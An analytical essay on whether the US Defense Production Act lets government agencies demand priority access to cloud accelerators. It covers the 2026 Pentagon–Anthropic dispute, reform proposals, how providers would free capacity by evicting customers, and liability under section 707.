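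The best argument for applying section 706 to the cloud comes from the definition of wire communication, which includes the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to" a transmission. Data centres send and receive enormous amounts of data by cable, so a President might claim that their servers are incidental to that traffic. In 2010 the sponsors of a Senate cybersecurity bill described section 706 as a very broad existing power over communications networks and wanted to replace it with a narrower one.

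For accelerators, though, this argument wrongly treats the network as primary, when the transmission is incidental to the computing. An accelerator that spends a week running an epidemic model uses the network only briefly. The power would fit a cloud company's fibre network much better than its servers.

Section 706's timing rules are another obstacle. The President could not take over wire facilities in a pandemic or after an AI accident unless he could also proclaim a state or threat of war. The radio power covers disasters, but the devices it reaches must be suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, and servers are not. The priority clause applies only to carriers, and most cloud companies are not acting as carriers when they rent out computers. In a war, section 706 might help an agency keep its connection to a cloud provider, but the DPA is a better basis for demanding computing.

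### What the provider already sells

Even if cloud services are covered, a provider can refuse an order if it does not perform the service requested or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms. Rozenshtein points out that both grounds apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", so Commerce could try to override a refusal.

Baker raises a more basic doubt about whether the government can impose new contracts. Section 101 refers to performance "under" contracts or orders, which could mean only those that already exist. But the same sentence lets the President require "acceptance" of contracts, a power that would have little purpose if it covered only contracts companies had already accepted. The DPAS and FEMA both treat new orders as binding. An agency can avoid this argument by placing its order under an existing cloud contract, such as those the Pentagon awarded to Amazon,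 Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022.

Deciding what counts as the same service is harder. A company that sells tokens from an AI model but does not rent out its accelerators could refuse an order for direct use of them. It would have to accept an order for more tokens, but those would be useless to an agency that wanted to run its own epidemic model.

The size of a cluster could also cause a dispute. A provider that has never connected more than 8,000 accelerators for one customer might call a single cluster of 25,000 a new service. The agency could reply that it wants more of an existing service. Its case would be stronger if its work could run on several smaller clusters, because the provider would then only have to supply more of the same product.

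Contract length may matter more than either. A provider that offers only multi-year deals could say that a three-year commitment is among its regular terms. An agency that needed 25,000 accelerators for two weeks might then have to pay for three years. At a dollar an hour for each accelerator, that would raise the cost from $8.4 million to $657 million. The agency could look for a provider with hourly rentals or ask Commerce to override the term.

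No rated order for time on a commercial cloud appears to be public, but that is weak evidence that none exists. The standard federal form for buying commercial products and services has a box for a DPAS rating, so a defence cloud contract could carry one without attracting attention. An order that forced a provider to move customers off thousands of accelerators would be much harder to keep secret.

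### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 shows how much depends on what the government asks for. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its Claude model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until Friday to accept the new terms. Officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the DPA to use its software without its agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to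 a supplier deciding which lawful uses were acceptable.

Lawyers disagreed about the threat partly because a DPA order could have taken several forms. The simplest order would have put the Pentagon's requests to Claude ahead of other customers'. Rozenshtein considers this use of the priority power well established. It was not in dispute, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude.

An order might instead have required Anthropic to supply the same model without the two restrictions. The government could argue that this would change only the terms of sale, not the product. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of its service and that it did not sell Claude to anyone without them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law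 & AI thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

*The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan 2026) explains that Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for government customers, already had fewer restrictions than the civilian version. This somewhat weakens the claim that the restrictions were an inseparable part of the product, although the two disputed ones applied to government customers too.

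The most demanding order would have made Anthropic retrain Claude to remove limits built into the model. Lee and colleagues, who practise at the law firm Jones Walker, argue that safety training shapes how a model behaves, so removing it produces a fundamentally different system. This is a good argument against compulsory retraining but a weaker one against changing the contract, since deleting a clause doesn't change the model.

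The government could have pointed out that the DPA's definition of services includes the "development" of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this, because under the major questions doctrine they expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive branch a very important power. He compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The DPA would be a stronger basis than the older law used against Apple, because it authorises some compulsion.

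AP also quoted Dodge as saying that the Act had never been used to compel a company to make a product it considered unsafe. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim said that turning the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)).

The Pentagon never tested its legal theory. By Thursday its spokesman was threatening only to end the partnership and declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On Friday President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a separate procurement law. The legal news site Lawfare reported that the company would continue to serve the military during a six-month transition.

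On the same day, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said preserved similar limits on surveillance and weapons. Anthropic sued 18 federal agencies and 17 officials on March 9. Lee and colleagues expected the case to test the DPA's powers of compulsion, but the court may not need to consider them because the Pentagon never issued a DPA order.

The same distinctions apply to a cloud provider:

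| What the agency wants | Example | The government's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| An existing service, ahead of other customers | Time on accelerators that the provider already rents out | Strong |
| An existing service on different terms | Two weeks from a provider that sells only three-year contracts | Uncertain, and probably dependent on Commerce or the allocation power |
| A new service | A sealed-off cluster for classified work from a provider that has none | Weak unless Congress clarifies the Act |

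An agency that wants 25,000 accelerators quickly should therefore ask for something as close as possible to a provider's standard product. Every special requirement gives the provider another reason to refuse and may take longer to resolve than it is worth.

### Baker's proposal to update the Act

Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, published his paper through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2021. He thought the government might seek priority access to cloud computing both during and outside a crisis, but he mainly recommended settling the Act's ambiguities before an emergency. If officials and companies argued over the law during a crisis, the government could get the computing power too late.

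Baker would reserve the allocation power for emergencies but have the government decide in peacetime what it permits. He suggests that the executive branch ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel how far the President may set the "manner", "conditions" and "extent" of an allocation, and that Congress add guidance. He worries that the power is so broad that Presidents may hesitate to use it. He names cloud storage, computing capacity and electricity as resources whose allocation the government should think through in advance.

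The government may also get what it needs without a formal allocation. Baker describes what he calls "soft" allocation, in which the Biden administration consulted vaccine makers and prioritised their contracts for materials, steering supplies to where they were needed. Officials could do something similar with computing by asking each large provider for a share of its accelerators and placing rated orders for the agreed amounts. This approach would work less well if the providers disagreed about who should give up the most.

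Officials would need to know where computing capacity is before they could allocate it sensibly. Section 705 of the Act lets the government survey companies and, if necessary, compel them to provide records. Baker would use it to assess the country's computing capacity and watch for approaching breakthroughs in AI. When he wrote, the most recent AI assessment listed by the Commerce Department was from 1994. He expects AI companies to resist, since many have no history of defence work, and suggests resolving objections early.

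Universities are another uncertain case. Some own large computing clusters, and the Act's definition of a "person" is broad enough to include them. But Commerce has separate regulations for priorities and for surveys, and only one of the two sets expressly mentions academic institutions. Baker thinks the Act's broad definition should prevail. A university could still argue that a rated order interfered with academic freedom, particularly if the university had no existing government contract or grant.

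He also asks whether an allocation order can override other laws. An order might, for example, require a data centre to run its diesel generators longer than its air-quality permit allows. Congress usually states explicitly when one law overrides another, and the DPA has no such general statement. A provider that followed the order might therefore still have to deal with the environmental regulator.

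Baker's approach is politically risky because asking Congress to clarify a power also invites it to restrict that power, and the threat to Anthropic has given lawmakers a reason to do so. But if officials avoid the debate, they may not learn what the law permits until a provider challenges an order.

### Dodge's public cloud

Dodge's plan mostly avoids the question of whether the Act covers services, because the government would own the machines. His paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator combines the Title III purchases with a Title I priority, which would move the government's order for GPUs ahead of other buyers' orders. A GPU is clearly a material, so a GPU designer could not avoid the order by arguing that the Act covers only goods. The paper does not propose taking capacity from existing private clouds.

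To use Title III, the President would normally have to find that the chips are essential to the national defense, that industry would not otherwise supply enough, and that buying them is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical solution. Congress must also approve purchases above $50 million. The President can waive these conditions in a national emergency, or if he determines that a shortfall would severely impair national defense capability. Dodge notes that Presidents often waive them.

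Money for the purchases would come from the DPA Fund. Dodge gives a price of up to $30,000 for an H100, so the $50 million limit would cover about 1,670 chips at that price. Congress put $588 million into the Fund in fiscal year 2024, enough for 19,600 chips. The Fund is capped at $750 million, excluding the current year's appropriation, which is enough for 25,000. Spending a full Fund on chips would leave nothing for servers, buildings or electricity, or for the other defence projects the Fund supports.

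Dodge therefore recommends that Congress raise both limits or make an exception for GPUs. Congress has made exceptions before, allowing up to $85 million for high-purity beryllium and $200 million for electronics that can withstand radiation. He also recommends that the President order a pilot public cloud, perhaps by expanding the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing. In 2024 that programme appeared to rely on private companies' clouds, so it would not yet have given the government its own computers.

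Dodge acknowledges that a large government purchase could displace other important users in the short term. A public cloud could reduce that problem in a later emergency, because the agency could interrupt research on government machines before asking a private provider to move its customers. The cloud would need to be large, and its users would have to accept interruptions. Dodge's plan sets aside no capacity for emergencies.

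His argument relies partly on treating GPUs as a "critical technology item", which depends on a presidential designation. In August 2026 the White House removed advanced cloud services and data centres from its list of critical and emerging technologies, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR from the US critical*. Agencies use the list for export controls, investment reviews and research priorities. Cloud services can still fall under the DPA, because the President can designate technologies separately and GPUs may also qualify as industrial resources. But a provider challenging an order could ask why the government considered its service critical after removing such services from the list.

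### What Congress has proposed in 2026

The June version of the DPA Modernization Act would make Dodge's plan easier to fund. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives would raise the DPA Fund's cap to $2 billion, enough to buy about 66,700 H100s at $30,000 each. It would also replace the requirement for Congress to approve large Title III purchases with written notice of those above $100 million.

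In return, it would remove the emergency waiver that Dodge relies on. The government would always have to make the findings about need and cost, but a senior official on the Defense Production Act Committee could make them instead of the President. In a sudden emergency, this might be faster or slower, depending on how quickly that official could gather the evidence.

The amendment would do less to clarify whether an agency can demand time on a private cloud. Its changes to the Act's definitions do not mention cloud computing or redefine services. Its waiver power might help an agency deal with the DPAS rules on refusals, but that power covers only regulations, so it could not fill gaps in the Act itself.

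Two smaller provisions might help officials prepare. The Defense Production Act Committee would have to hold a practice exercise at least once every five years, which could include a computing shortage. Each agency would have to submit an annual list of all its priority ratings and say whether it had used them. If agencies already place rated orders for cloud services, those lists would show the committee how often they do so and what they ask providers to supply.

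## Freeing capacity in a running cloud

Even if a priority rating covers cloud services, a provider that accepts the agency's order still has to find 25,000 accelerators. It cannot fill the order from stock, as a chip designer might, because customers use computing time as the machines produce it, and any idle time is lost.

### What "first in line" can mean

The agency could be first in line for machines the provider is about to install, machines other customers give up, or machines running someone else's work.

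During the pandemic, in March 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that first responders, health and emergency services and critical government infrastructure would have top priority for "new cloud capacity". This rule interrupts nobody's work, and at a large provider it could supply a lot of computing power. Amazon expected to receive about $3 billion worth of Nvidia server racks every month after August 2026, according to internal emails reported by Business Insider and relayed by Singh (2026). At an assumed $4 million for a rack of 72 accelerators, that is 54,000 accelerators a month, so the agency's order would take about two weeks of deliveries. But Amazon was storing some of the racks in warehouses because its data centres lacked the electricity to run them. The deliveries also go to many sites, and other customers have probably booked most of the machines already.

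Waiting for customers to leave could be quicker. Suppose a region has 30,000 accelerators without long contracts, and each day a fifth of those still in other hands come free. If the provider gives every one of them to the agency, the agency's total after n days is:

accelerators received = 30,000 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

The agency gets 6,000 on the first day and 4,800 on the second, and has a total of about 25,000 after eight days. If only a tenth come free each day, reaching that total takes about 17 days. Customers who want to start new work also have to wait, but jobs already running continue.

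The DPAS does not mention these three options, but the choice among them depends largely on the delivery date in the order, because a supplier has to interrupt unrated work only if it cannot meet the date otherwise. An agency that needs everything tomorrow depends on eviction, while one that asked for 6,000 accelerators on Monday and the rest over the following week might cause very few evictions.

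### Committed, on-demand and interruptible capacity

Customers with committed capacity reserve machines for a fixed period. Google Cloud gives them exclusive access to the reserved machines and describes the assurance of getting them as "very high". Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, a customer can book them up to eight weeks ahead, for between one and 182 days. The limit is 256 servers, or 2,048 accelerators at eight to a server, which is about a twelfth of what the agency wants.

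On-demand customers pay for what they use and make no commitment. They may find no machines available, but they can keep one they have started until they stop it, unless the provider interrupts it for technical reasons. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* says Google gives one hour's notice before stopping a standard machine with accelerators.

Cloud providers sell spare capacity as "spot" machines, which they may take back at any time in return for a discount of up to 91% at Google. AWS gives two minutes' warning, according to its *Taking Advantage of Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Interruption Notices*. Microsoft's Azure gives 30 seconds, according to *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*. Google gives none by default, although customers can ask for 120 seconds, and the machine then has up to 30 seconds to shut down.

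An agency could rent spot machines without a rated order, but it might not keep them for long. Microsoft publishes hourly eviction rates for each type of machine. At 10% an hour, the example in its documentation, a machine has about an 8% chance of lasting a full day.

Google also sells a compromise called Flex-start. The customer waits until machines are available, then keeps them for up to seven days without Google reclaiming them. A provider with many such customers can expect all of those machines to come free within a week, which makes waiting a more realistic alternative to evicting customers.

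Providers don't publish how much of their capacity falls into each category. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that the company had "sold out all the big chunks" for 2027 but always kept some capacity for on-demand customers, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. Jassy has a commercial reason to describe demand as strong, but InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) mentions engineers who had trouble getting even ordinary on-demand machines. Much of the on-demand capacity is therefore probably in use.

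### How schedulers rank and evict jobs

A scheduler is the software that decides which job runs on which machine, and when. Many accelerator clusters use a scheduler called Slurm, which *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) describes as the de facto foundation of modern GPU clusters. Slurm can score each job by adding up weighted factors, such as the job's waiting time, its size and its owner's recent computing use. An administrator could put government jobs first by giving them a weight larger than all the others combined.

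Some schedulers also evict jobs. *DeepShare* (2026) describes one for clusters that several organisations share. The scheduler places guaranteed jobs before best-effort jobs. Within each group, it prioritises jobs from organisations that have received the least of their promised share, then jobs expected to finish soonest. When a guaranteed job needs room, the scheduler compares how disruptive it would be to evict different sets of best-effort jobs, and reserves the chosen machine before clearing it. If several jobs share one accelerator, it must evict them all.

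DeepShare never evicts a guaranteed job. If evicting best-effort jobs can't free enough capacity, the new job stays in the queue. A provider with a similar scheduler would need to add a class above "guaranteed" to fill a rated order that required more capacity than the interruptible machines could supply. The software change would be small, but it would break the promise that other customers relied on when planning their work.

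Providers already try to limit evictions because they annoy customers and waste computation. *GFS* (2025) presents a scheduler that plans ahead by forecasting each customer's demand. It brought benefits of about $460,000 a month in a production cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. A forecast based on customers' normal behaviour would probably not anticipate a sudden government order.

The provider also controls only part of the scheduling. A company that has committed to 4,000 accelerators usually runs its own scheduler on them. The provider can see that the accelerators are busy, but the customer knows which jobs could wait until next week. If the provider has to take 1,000 of them, it will do less harm by letting the customer choose which jobs to stop.

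### A region with 100,000 accelerators

In a hypothetical region, all 100,000 accelerators are in use: 70,000 committed, 20,000 on-demand and 10,000 interruptible. If the agency can use any of them, the provider can fill the order for 25,000 without taking machines from committed customers. It would take all the interruptible machines and 15,000, or three quarters, of the on-demand machines.

This order of eviction follows the customers' contracts. The DPAS does not require it, since all three groups are unrated. A provider might prefer to interrupt one large committed customer instead of thousands of small ones.

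The result changes with the agency's requirements and with how much capacity the provider has committed:

| Case | Interruptible taken | On-demand taken | Committed taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any machines will do | 10,000 of 10,000 | 15,000 of 20,000 | None |
| Any machines will do, but 90,000 are committed | 3,000 of 3,000 | 7,000 of 7,000 | 15,000 of 90,000 |
| All 25,000 must share one fast network | 2,500 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 20,000 | 17,500 of 70,000 |
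| Only sites with 30,000 accelerators have security approval | 3,000 of 10,000 | 6,000 of 20,000 | 16,000 of 70,000 |

Conditions in 2026 may be closer to those in the fuller region in the table. If providers have sold nearly all their capacity under long contracts, a large order will take capacity from committed customers even when the agency has no special requirements.

The network case assumes four halls of 25,000 accelerators, each with its own fast network and the same mix of customers. The agency needs a whole hall, so work on 17,500 committed accelerators has to stop. The provider could then move that work to the other three halls by evicting 7,500 interruptible and 10,000 on-demand machines there. The same customers would lose capacity as in the simplest case, but committed customers in the agency's hall would also have to stop, move and restart their jobs. A committed job that needed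 10,000 accelerators on one network could not move, because each of the other halls can free only 7,500.

Many regions may have no network of 25,000 accelerators. A single Capacity Block contains at most 512, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML expands to P4d instances* (2024). AI companies rent much larger clusters under private contracts, but few providers could clear one of 25,000. If the largest hall in a region held 20,000, the provider could not fill an order for 25,000 on one network there, whatever the order's priority.

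The last case assumes that the approved sites have the same mix of customers as the whole region. The provider takes all 9,000 uncommitted machines there and 16,000 of the 21,000 committed ones. It might try to move the displaced customers to unapproved sites, but many of them probably chose an approved site because they also work for the government. The agency could displace other agencies, some of which might have rated orders of their own.

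The provider should also free machines by stopping whole jobs where it can, rather than choosing machines at random. If it took three quarters of the on-demand machines at random, a job running on eight of them would have only a 0.0015% chance of keeping all eight. Almost every job of that size would stop, and many of the 5,000 accelerators left to on-demand customers would be useless until those customers reorganised their work.

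### How much work an eviction destroys

Long jobs protect themselves by saving a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume, at regular intervals. When a job stops, it loses whatever it has done since the last one. The provider may stop it at any point in the interval, so the average loss is half an interval, plus the time the job takes to restart:

accelerator-hours lost = accelerators × (checkpoint interval ÷ 2 + restart time)

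A job on 4,000 accelerators that saves a checkpoint every two hours and restarts in 15 minutes loses 5,000 accelerator-hours on average when interrupted. If it stops just before a checkpoint, it loses 9,000. If all 25,000 evicted accelerators were running such jobs, the average loss would be 31,250 accelerator-hours, or 106,250 with checkpoints every eight hours.

Customers choose the interval by balancing the time that saving takes against the risk of a failure. A common approximation for the best interval is:

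checkpoint interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes two minutes, the best interval between saves is about 49 minutes for a job that fails every ten hours on average, and four hours for one that fails every ten days. Customers with reliable machines therefore save less often, and they lose more work in a sudden eviction than spot customers, who expect to be interrupted.

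A warning helps only if it is long enough to save a checkpoint. A very large AI model's checkpoint might be 14 terabytes, which takes 140 seconds to save at 100 gigabytes a second, 20 seconds longer than AWS's two-minute warning. The customer also has to save it somewhere other than the server's own disks, because data on those disks disappears when AWS stops the server, as AWS's *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions* explains. Under the DPAS, a provider has at least six hours to answer an emergency order, and it could use part of that time to warn customers. An hour's warning would be enough for most jobs that can save on request.

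For customers who use checkpoints, the lost work is usually a smaller problem than the wait. If an agency keeps 25,000 accelerators for two weeks, it uses 8.4 million accelerator-hours, and the 31,250 hours lost at the start are less than 0.4% of that. But the evicted customers may have nowhere else to run their jobs in the meantime.

### Training, simulation and serving users

These calculations apply best to training, in which thousands of accelerators work in sync to build one AI model. A training job usually needs a fast network, and losing one server can stop it, but with good checkpoints it can pause for days and then resume. Agencies will rarely need to train a large model from scratch in an emergency, so providers are more likely to interrupt training to free capacity than to run it for the government.

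A detailed weather forecast may need all its processors on one fast network because they exchange results at every step. An epidemic forecast may consist of thousands of runs with different assumptions about how the disease spreads. Because these runs are separate, the agency can ask for accelerators in any location, and if the provider takes back a machine, the agency repeats only the run on that machine.

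Serving means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Each copy of the model may need only one server or a few, so the provider can spread the copies across many sites. A service that lost 375 of its 500 copies might still work, although many users would get slow answers or none. Eviction destroys little stored work, but it affects users immediately, and a checkpoint does not reduce that harm.

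The provider should therefore stop some training jobs entirely and leave the others running. With live services, it may do less harm by shutting down a few copies of each than by closing one service completely.

On-demand capacity probably includes many live services. Google recommends it for serving models and for experiments, and recommends spot machines for batch processing, which can wait. Google's customers run most large training jobs on reservations if they follow its advice. The order in the simplest case above would then shut down many services people were using, while leaving training jobs on committed machines running. That follows the contracts, but it might be the wrong choice in an emergency.

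### What else has to be ready

The agency cannot use a cleared machine immediately. AWS ends each Capacity Block 30 minutes early to clean the servers before the next customer uses them, and an hour early for some larger systems.

The agency then has to move its data. A petabyte takes more than nine days to transfer at 10 gigabits a second and about 22 hours at 100 gigabits a second. Ten terabytes of data for an epidemic model would take about two hours on the slower connection. An agency investigating an AI accident might have to move far more, including the model, its training data and records of what it did.

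Software can cause a longer delay. Programs written for Nvidia's chips do not run directly on the chips that Google and Amazon design, and engineers may need weeks or months to adapt a complicated program. The order should therefore name the kinds of accelerator the agency can use. If half of the 100,000 accelerators in the example were the wrong kind, the provider would have only 15,000 uncommitted ones to offer and would have to take the other 10,000 from committed customers.

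Security approval is harder to speed up. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services that handle unclassified federal data. Its approval covers particular services and facilities, so a provider may have it in some regions but not others. An official at the agency using the service must also accept the system's risks, a decision known as an authority to operate. These steps have often taken months. Classified work needs isolated networks, protected buildings and staff with security clearances, which a provider cannot add to an ordinary data centre in a few days.

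A priority rating does not replace any of these approvals. The agency can save time by using services it already has permission to use, or by removing personal details from its data so that the data needs less protection. This might be practical for an epidemic forecast, but probably not for a classified military system. An order for such a system might have to rely on the few clouds built for classified work, even if ordinary clouds had plenty of accelerators.

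People have to do all this work, and the DPA cannot compel them to. In 2020, Washington State needed a system to track hospital beds, staff and equipment. Microsoft says employees from across the company volunteered to help with such projects, and the state launched the system within 12 days. That was fast, but the system expanded an existing product. If 25,000 accelerators sat idle for 12 days while engineers prepared the software, the government would waste 7.2 million accelerator-hours. It would do better to prepare the software first and set the delivery date for when it can start using the accelerators.

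One advantage of taking machines that are already running is that their data centre has the power connection they need. The agency's chips alone need up to 17.5 megawatts. Singh cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GPUs use about 40% of the electricity in the most advanced AI data centres, which would bring the total to about 44 megawatts. A new site might wait years for a connection of that size. If the emergency has damaged the electricity grid, though, the provider may be unable to run the machines for anyone.

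### How Microsoft coped with shortages

Microsoft's experience in 2020 is the best-documented case of a large provider giving emergency users priority. As offices and schools closed, demand rose faster than the company could install servers. In late March, Microsoft reported that the success rate for starting some kinds of machine had fallen below its usual 99.99% in seven regions across Europe, Asia and Brazil, including London and Paris.

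Microsoft limited free offers and restricted certain resources for new subscriptions. It moved some Xbox gaming work out of busy data centres in Britain and Asia, and its engineers rewrote software to use fewer machines. Over one weekend, they made video processing in Teams, the company's meeting service, ten times more efficient. Microsoft also reserved capacity for first responders and automatically approved requests for more capacity from customers that provided essential services.

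Microsoft did not describe any of these measures as evicting a paying customer, and said it had no significant service disruptions. This is Microsoft's own account, but it suggests that a provider should look for capacity first in its free users' workloads, its own products and wasteful software. In the example, if Microsoft's own services used 10,000 of the committed accelerators and could run on half as many, the provider could evict 5,000 fewer on-demand machines.

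The same methods would probably free less in 2026, because a provider already short of machines for its own services has little left to give up before customers are affected. In 2020, Microsoft had spare hardware in warehouses and mostly needed ordinary servers. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Eyes Massive Data Center Push To Triple Computing Power*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says Microsoft has been turning customers away and restricting subscriptions. In August, a server shortage contributed to an eight-hour outage at GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers. GitHub sent some American traffic through foreign data centres and rented machines from AWS. Xbox later told subscribers it would limit their game streaming time.

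### Critical services the provider cannot see

Hospitals, utilities and emergency call centres rent the same kinds of machine as other customers. Many of their systems, such as patient records and billing, run on ordinary processors, so an order for accelerators would not affect them directly. But a hospital may use accelerators to analyse scans or write up doctors' notes, and a power company may use them to predict demand. An order for ordinary servers would put far more of these organisations' systems at risk.

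A cloud provider can see who pays for an account, which machines it uses and how busy they are, but usually not what the programs do. Customers may encrypt their data, and contracts and privacy rules limit what the provider may inspect. The provider might know that 80 accelerators have been busy all night, but not whether they were analyzing X-rays or generating advertisements.

The account name may not help either, because many organisations use the cloud through another company. RapidDeploy, for example, runs its software for emergency call centres on Microsoft's government cloud, so Microsoft's customer is RapidDeploy rather than the call centres that depend on it. A small software firm with an unfamiliar name could support hundreds of hospitals in the same way. One account may also contain both a vital service and tests that could stop at any time.

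Microsoft had to gather this information after the pandemic began. Jeremy Hollett, an engineering manager at Azure, started a worldwide list of customers that provided critical services and of the Azure products each used. The list included first responders and health care providers, but also energy companies that powered hospitals, shops that sold essential supplies and banks that processed loans for small businesses. His team then built a dashboard to watch those customers' systems day and night.

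The list helped Microsoft protect customers it knew about, but it left out the suppliers those customers relied on unless someone had told Microsoft about them. Contract type does not identify critical customers either, since a hospital may rent by the hour and an advertising company may have a three-year commitment.

If the provider asked all affected customers to declare critical services before it evicted anyone, most would have a reason to claim one, and the provider could not check thousands of claims in the six hours that an emergency order may allow for a reply. It could first reclaim machines that obviously run its own tests or have stood idle for days, and keep a small reserve to quickly restore any service it stopped by mistake. In the example, a reserve of 1,000 accelerators would mean freeing 26,000 instead of 25,000.

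## Displaced customers, compensation and court challenges

Suppose the provider evicts a software company that rents 1,000 accelerators at a dollar an hour each, and the agency keeps the machines for two weeks. The company saves $336,000 in rent, but if it finds replacements at $1.50 an hour, it pays $504,000 and is $168,000 worse off. If it finds none, it may lose customers of its own, which could cost far more. The provider loses little because the agency pays for the machines instead.

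Under American law, the software company usually bears this loss. Section 707 of the DPA protects the provider from damages claims, and the government has no contract with the company.

### What section 707 covers

Under a single sentence in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A provider can therefore comply without first settling whether the government had the power to issue the order.

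In 1952 Congress deleted the word "his" before "compliance". A company can therefore argue that the section also protects it when another company's compliance prevents it from meeting its own obligations. If a software company fails to serve a hospital because its cloud provider obeyed a rated order, it could use this argument against the hospital's claim. The protection may pass down a chain of contracts in this way, leaving the final user with the loss.

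However, the section does not require a customer to pay for computing it never received, and a customer with a contractual right to cancel could probably still cancel. A service credit, the discount that many cloud companies give after an outage, is harder to classify because the provider could call it a penalty and the customer could call it part of the agreed price.

Section 707 also protects a provider only from liability for losses that the order caused. If a provider takes 30,000 accelerators from customers to fill an order for 25,000 and rents the other 5,000 to a higher bidder, section 707 would not protect it from claims by the customers who lost those 5,000.

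### Eastern Air Lines and informal requests

In the mid-1960s Eastern Air Lines agreed to buy or lease nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft for about half a billion dollars. Ninety arrived late, by a total of 7,426 days. McDonnell Douglas, formed when Douglas merged with McDonnell, blamed the Vietnam War for the delays, but Eastern won a judgment of $24.6 million. In *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial.

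Civil airliners then had the same DO rating as military aircraft. By the end of 1965 the Pentagon wanted to remove the civil rating so that its own orders would go first. After airlines and manufacturers objected, the two sides informally agreed that civil aircraft would keep their rating, but manufacturers would put particular military orders first when the Pentagon asked. Officials warned companies that if they resisted, a formal directive would follow. Douglas's engine and landing gear suppliers complied, which delayed parts for Eastern's jets.

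The trial judge told the jury to excuse only delays that resulted from formal government orders. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, partly because the contracts excused delays due to "any act of government" or "governmental priorities", and it considered a request backed by the threat of compulsion to be such an act. The court also held that section 707 covered informal requests, since Congress had not defined "order" and courts had accepted informal orders under earlier wartime laws. The judges thought a narrower rule would favour companies that held back over those that cooperated quickly.

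Eastern could still have won some damages at a new trial, because the court excused only delays that the government's policy had proximately caused, meaning the link had to be reasonably direct. The airline blamed bad management at Douglas, so a jury would have had to decide which delays came from the war. The amount was also hard to prove. Eastern's expert put its lost profits at $23.4 million, while Douglas's expert calculated that late delivery had saved the airline at least $1.3 million.

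A supplier that is immune from lawsuits can still lose income when deliveries are late. Eastern paid for each jet on delivery, and delays to Douglas's two main jet models contributed to a cash shortage so severe that the manufacturer's creditors insisted on a merger.

### Hercules and the supplier's own costs

A supplier may also want the government to repay the costs of an order. Two chemical companies sought this in the Supreme Court case *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). They had made the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA contracts between 1964 and 1968. Veterans later sued, claiming that dioxin in the herbicide had made them ill, and the manufacturers agreed to a $180 million settlement. Hercules paid $18.8 million of it and Wm. T. Thompson paid $3.1 million. Together they spent more than $9 million defending the lawsuits.

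Thompson argued that the government had implicitly promised to cover such losses when it compelled the company to make the product to military specifications. The Supreme Court rejected the companies' claims by six votes to two. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so the Court thought it unlikely that a contracting officer had made such an open-ended promise. It held that section 707 "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity". The section gives a company a defence in court but does not require the government to reimburse the company if that defence fails.

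Justice Breyer, in dissent, would have let the companies try to prove their claim. They alleged that the government knew more than they did about the dangers and had forced at least one of them to accept the work. He thought it plausible that the government had implicitly accepted part of the risk, perhaps up to a fixed limit.

The Court did not decide whether section 707 covers injuries like those the veterans claimed. The government argued that the section protects a supplier only from customers whose orders a priority order delays or displaces. Even this narrow reading would protect the cloud provider from the software company, but not from a patient harmed after a hospital's computer system shut down.

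### When a cloud provider breaks a service guarantee

Cloud contracts often guarantee that a service will be available for a certain share of each month. A 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, so a two-week eviction would break it. But standard contracts usually limit the customer's remedy to service credits and exclude outages caused by events beyond the provider's reasonable control. A rated order would probably fall within that exclusion, especially if the contract mentions government priorities, as the Eastern contracts did. The customer might then receive no credit.

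A provider is safest with a written order. *Eastern* suggests that a telephone call from an official could be enough if the official made clear that compulsion would follow. A provider that gave hospitals priority on its own initiative, as Microsoft did in 2020, would have a weaker claim to protection and would have to rely mainly on the terms of its contracts.

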